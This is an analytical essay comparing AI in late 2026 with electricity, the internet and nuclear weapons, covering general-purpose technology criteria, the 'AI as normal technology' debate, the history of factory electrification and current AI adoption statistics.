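| Internet | Moderate: it changed office work but raised measured productivity little | Moderate: it enriched a few companies and made surveillance easier | Moderate: researchers share results faster | Small |
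| AI in late 2026 | Small | Moderate: governments already compete over it | Large in mathematics and programming, small in most fields | Small |
| AI that could do almost all mental work | Possibly larger than any other | Possibly larger than any other | Possibly larger than any other | Possibly as large as nuclear weapons, or larger |

No earlier technology ranks first in every column of the table. Only the AI described in the last row might, and nobody has built it yet. Today's AI has affected output much less than electricity has, and it is far less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

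The column on power depends mainly on how easily rivals can copy a technology. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, as Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*. Electricity had no such winner, because any country could buy generators. Nuclear weapons stayed with a few states partly because the materials are hard to make. AI partly resembles both, since rivals match a new model within months but need scarce chips to do so.

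### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it changes most of the economy instead of one industry. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria:

1. It spreads to most industries.
2. It keeps getting better and cheaper.
3. It prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

Electricity meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology: it is used in many industries, it kept improving, and it led to new products. Nuclear weapons, despite their importance, fail the first. AI clearly meets the second, since the price of a given level of ability falls several-fold each year. It is also spreading to many industries and has led to new products such as coding agents, so most economists would probably accept it as general-purpose even if it never became much more capable.

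The third criterion helps explain why these technologies take so long to pay off. An electric motor does little for a household until someone invents the washing machine, and manufacturers have little reason to invent one until many homes have electricity. Each side waits for the other, so progress can be slower than would be best for both.

### Three grades of transformative AI

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scale that could include nuclear weapons as well as electricity. They start with change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Abolishing electricity, for example, would shut down hospitals and trade and kill a great many people. They then ask how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

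| Grade | Change required | Historical example | How AI might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one field | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models used throughout the economy |
| Radically transformative | A sharp change in long-run measures of wealth and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most paid work or much of science |

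The top grade matches the usual meaning of "transformative AI". Their middle grade, which has the same name, is a lower standard.

On this scale, AI is probably already narrowly transformative in programming and mathematics. It may be broad enough for the middle level, but it has not yet produced the economy-wide rise in productivity that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider a key sign of that level.

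They admit that no technology has clearly reached the top grade alone. The industrial revolution needed coal, factories and railways as well as steam engines. But they suggest that AI is less like one invention than a method for producing many, including machine vision, translation and robotics. They also warn that a technology need not move up the scale one grade at a time. Nuclear weapons never led to a broader transformation, and AI could bring radical change without a milder version first to serve as a warning.

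### A technology that can invent

Printing spread ideas, microscopes revealed bacteria, and computers did calculations too long for any person, but people still had to think of the next invention. AI can now do part of that work. Genewein and colleagues mention mathematical proofs by AI and an AI-assisted project that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. In another project, AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

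The best reason to think AI could surpass every earlier technology is that it could design many of the products that make it useful. People had to design the washing machine and other products that made the electric motor useful. If AI also improved itself, it could meet the second and third criteria for a general-purpose technology, continued improvement and the creation of further inventions, without depending on a limited supply of human inventors.

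AI is still far from doing this in every field. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

However, large changes may not require better inventors. Genewein and colleagues use "Cognitive Industrialization" to describe what could happen if the mental work AI does today became as cheap and standardised as factory goods. They think this is likely even if the best models stop improving. If the models keep improving, they expect a series of transformations more than a single jump on the day AGI arrives, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another.

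### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most influential case against treating AI as exceptional. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

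They argue that AI has little effect on society when a laboratory develops it. The benefits and dangers come when people put it to use, which requires several steps. The essay separates methods, applications and adoption, and Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* split adoption in two:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
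| Products | Coding agents | Studies of how much they help users | Making a capable system reliable |
| Early adoption | Programmers learning to use agents | Surveys | Learning time and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Companies making custom software for each team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and habits |

A better model may not be a better product, partly because it may not be much more reliable. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company could give it only those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, and then someone would have to check everything. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. In his July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan reported that the accuracy of models from three leading companies had risen dramatically in about two years, while their reliability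 had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and he thinks it has barely begun even in software. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could complete only 1.5 times as many projects, because someone would still have to find out what customers need, test the product and take responsibility for it.

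Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence would make people powerless. They argue that human ability depends much more on knowledge and tools than on biology. A modern doctor has much the same brain as an ancient one but can do far more, and AI is another tool that extends what people can do. Some tasks, such as predicting the exact weather a year ahead, also have limits that no intelligence can overcome. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI working alone and people working with AI.

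This argument depends on people continuing to improve on what AI can do alone. In chess, a strong player with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but the human partner now contributes almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks are like chess, where vast calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage. Recent results in mathematics suggest that more tasks are like this than they expected.

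Their argument about safety is largely separate. They think people can control AI by limiting what it may do, without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, than restrict powerful AI to a few companies or governments. Such restrictions would concentrate power for no good reason if AI is a normal technology, but resilience alone may not be enough if it isn't.

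In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He does not expect self-improvement in a laboratory to put everyone out of work, because testing drugs, changing laws and collecting professional knowledge would still take time. He also accepted one version of the claim that AGI already exists. He thinks today's models could transform the economy even if they never improved, but that this would take a couple of decades.

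In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects and how institutions should change. They say identifying an obstacle is only the starting point, though many discussions of AI end there. For instance, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster. The prediction of "decades" is therefore less fixed, since governments and companies could choose to shorten the delay.

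### Why electric factories took forty years

The main historical evidence for a long delay comes from the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, often on several floors of a narrow building, and the whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use.

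Thomas Edison opened his first American central power station in 1882. Many factory owners who adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work almost unchanged. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

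Making full use of electric motors usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to replace factories that still made money. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new factories. Around 1900, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about another twenty years for them to provide half. Manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

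The economic gains from steam also came slowly. According to the IMF (2025), the historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830 because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 5% of the economy and raises its productivity by 4% a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to overall growth.

### Could AI install itself?

AI avoids some of these delays. It reaches users through computers and phones they already own, so companies don't have to build new premises to use it. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can also write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach employees how to use it, and suggest a better way to organise the work.

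Narayanan compares companies that want AI as a "drop-in" replacement for workers with factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors but did not reorganise their factories. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company is already organised around people who read messages, use ordinary software and ask questions. An AI that could do this reliably might fit in much as a new employee does. The company could then replace workers without reorganising, though it would miss the further gains that reorganising could bring.

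AI cannot authorize its own use. It could draft a new hospital procedure in a minute, but doctors, insurers and regulators would still have to accept it. Cotra and Narayanan discuss another delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Some products, such as self-driving cars, have to fail in real use before developers can correct them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also deny that AGI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

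New companies could bypass reluctant old ones, as new factories did during electrification. If companies built around AI start with 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to everyone else's doubles each year, they would have half the market in about seven years. If the ratio doubled every three years, it would take about twenty. The faster rate is plausible for software or translation, where a newcomer needs little equipment and few licences. Hospitals, schools and electricity networks are likely to be closer to the slower rate, or slower still. AI will therefore probably spread faster than factory electrification did, but with much larger differences between industries.

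### Replies and a test of the theory

Critics mostly reject the comparison with earlier tools. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. If AI can't yet do a task, a developer can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. This probably works for many skills, but it seems less likely to work for rare decisions whose results take years to appear.

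Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* forecast of rapid progress, disputes the claim about human limits, arguing that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at modern tasks such as forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they never claimed it did, because people forecast with data, training and software. They call their own thesis "almost tautological" to those who accept its account of how technology affects society, and say a new breakthrough in AI's abilities should not make anyone doubt it. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to refute without evidence of rapid social change.

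They did make two predictions about AI's abilities. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, especially teams using simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about forecasting is close to failing. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

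The evidence on persuasion also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute their exact prediction, because donating to a good cause is not clearly against the giver's interests, but it suggests human persuaders are much easier to beat than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

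### How widely people use AI in late 2026

Their prediction of slow adoption has held up better. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) includes the Census Bureau's figure for American businesses, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives the figure for employees. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* covers profits, and OpenAI announced its number of users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

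| Figure | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of US businesses use AI (Census Bureau) | Most businesses do not yet report using it | How much they use it, or how many people work there: a bakery counts as much as a bank |
| 16% of US employees use AI at work daily (Gallup) | Regular use is still a minority habit | Whether "daily" means two minutes or six hours, or whether the work improves |
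| 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit (McKinsey) | Most companies see no financial result | The size of the effect, or gains that competition passes on to customers |
| 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products each week (OpenAI) | About one person in seven has tried them recently enough to count | How many use them for work, how long they spend, or what they gain |

AI use varies widely by industry and frequency. More than 60% of computing and publishing businesses use AI, according to the Census figures. Gallup found that 53% of employees use it at least a few times a year, more than three times the share who use it daily. McKinsey's 37% figure was flat even though the models had improved greatly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if organisations are the main obstacle to adoption.

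AI can be widely used and still have a small economic effect. Narayanan's slides give an older estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. This raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which implies that each hour of use was about 25% more productive. If the 16% of employees who now use AI daily spent one hour of an eight-hour day on it, that would be 2% of all working hours, and the same 25% gain would raise total output by only 0.5%. To match electricity's effect, people would have to use AI for many more hours, or agents would have to work unsupervised.
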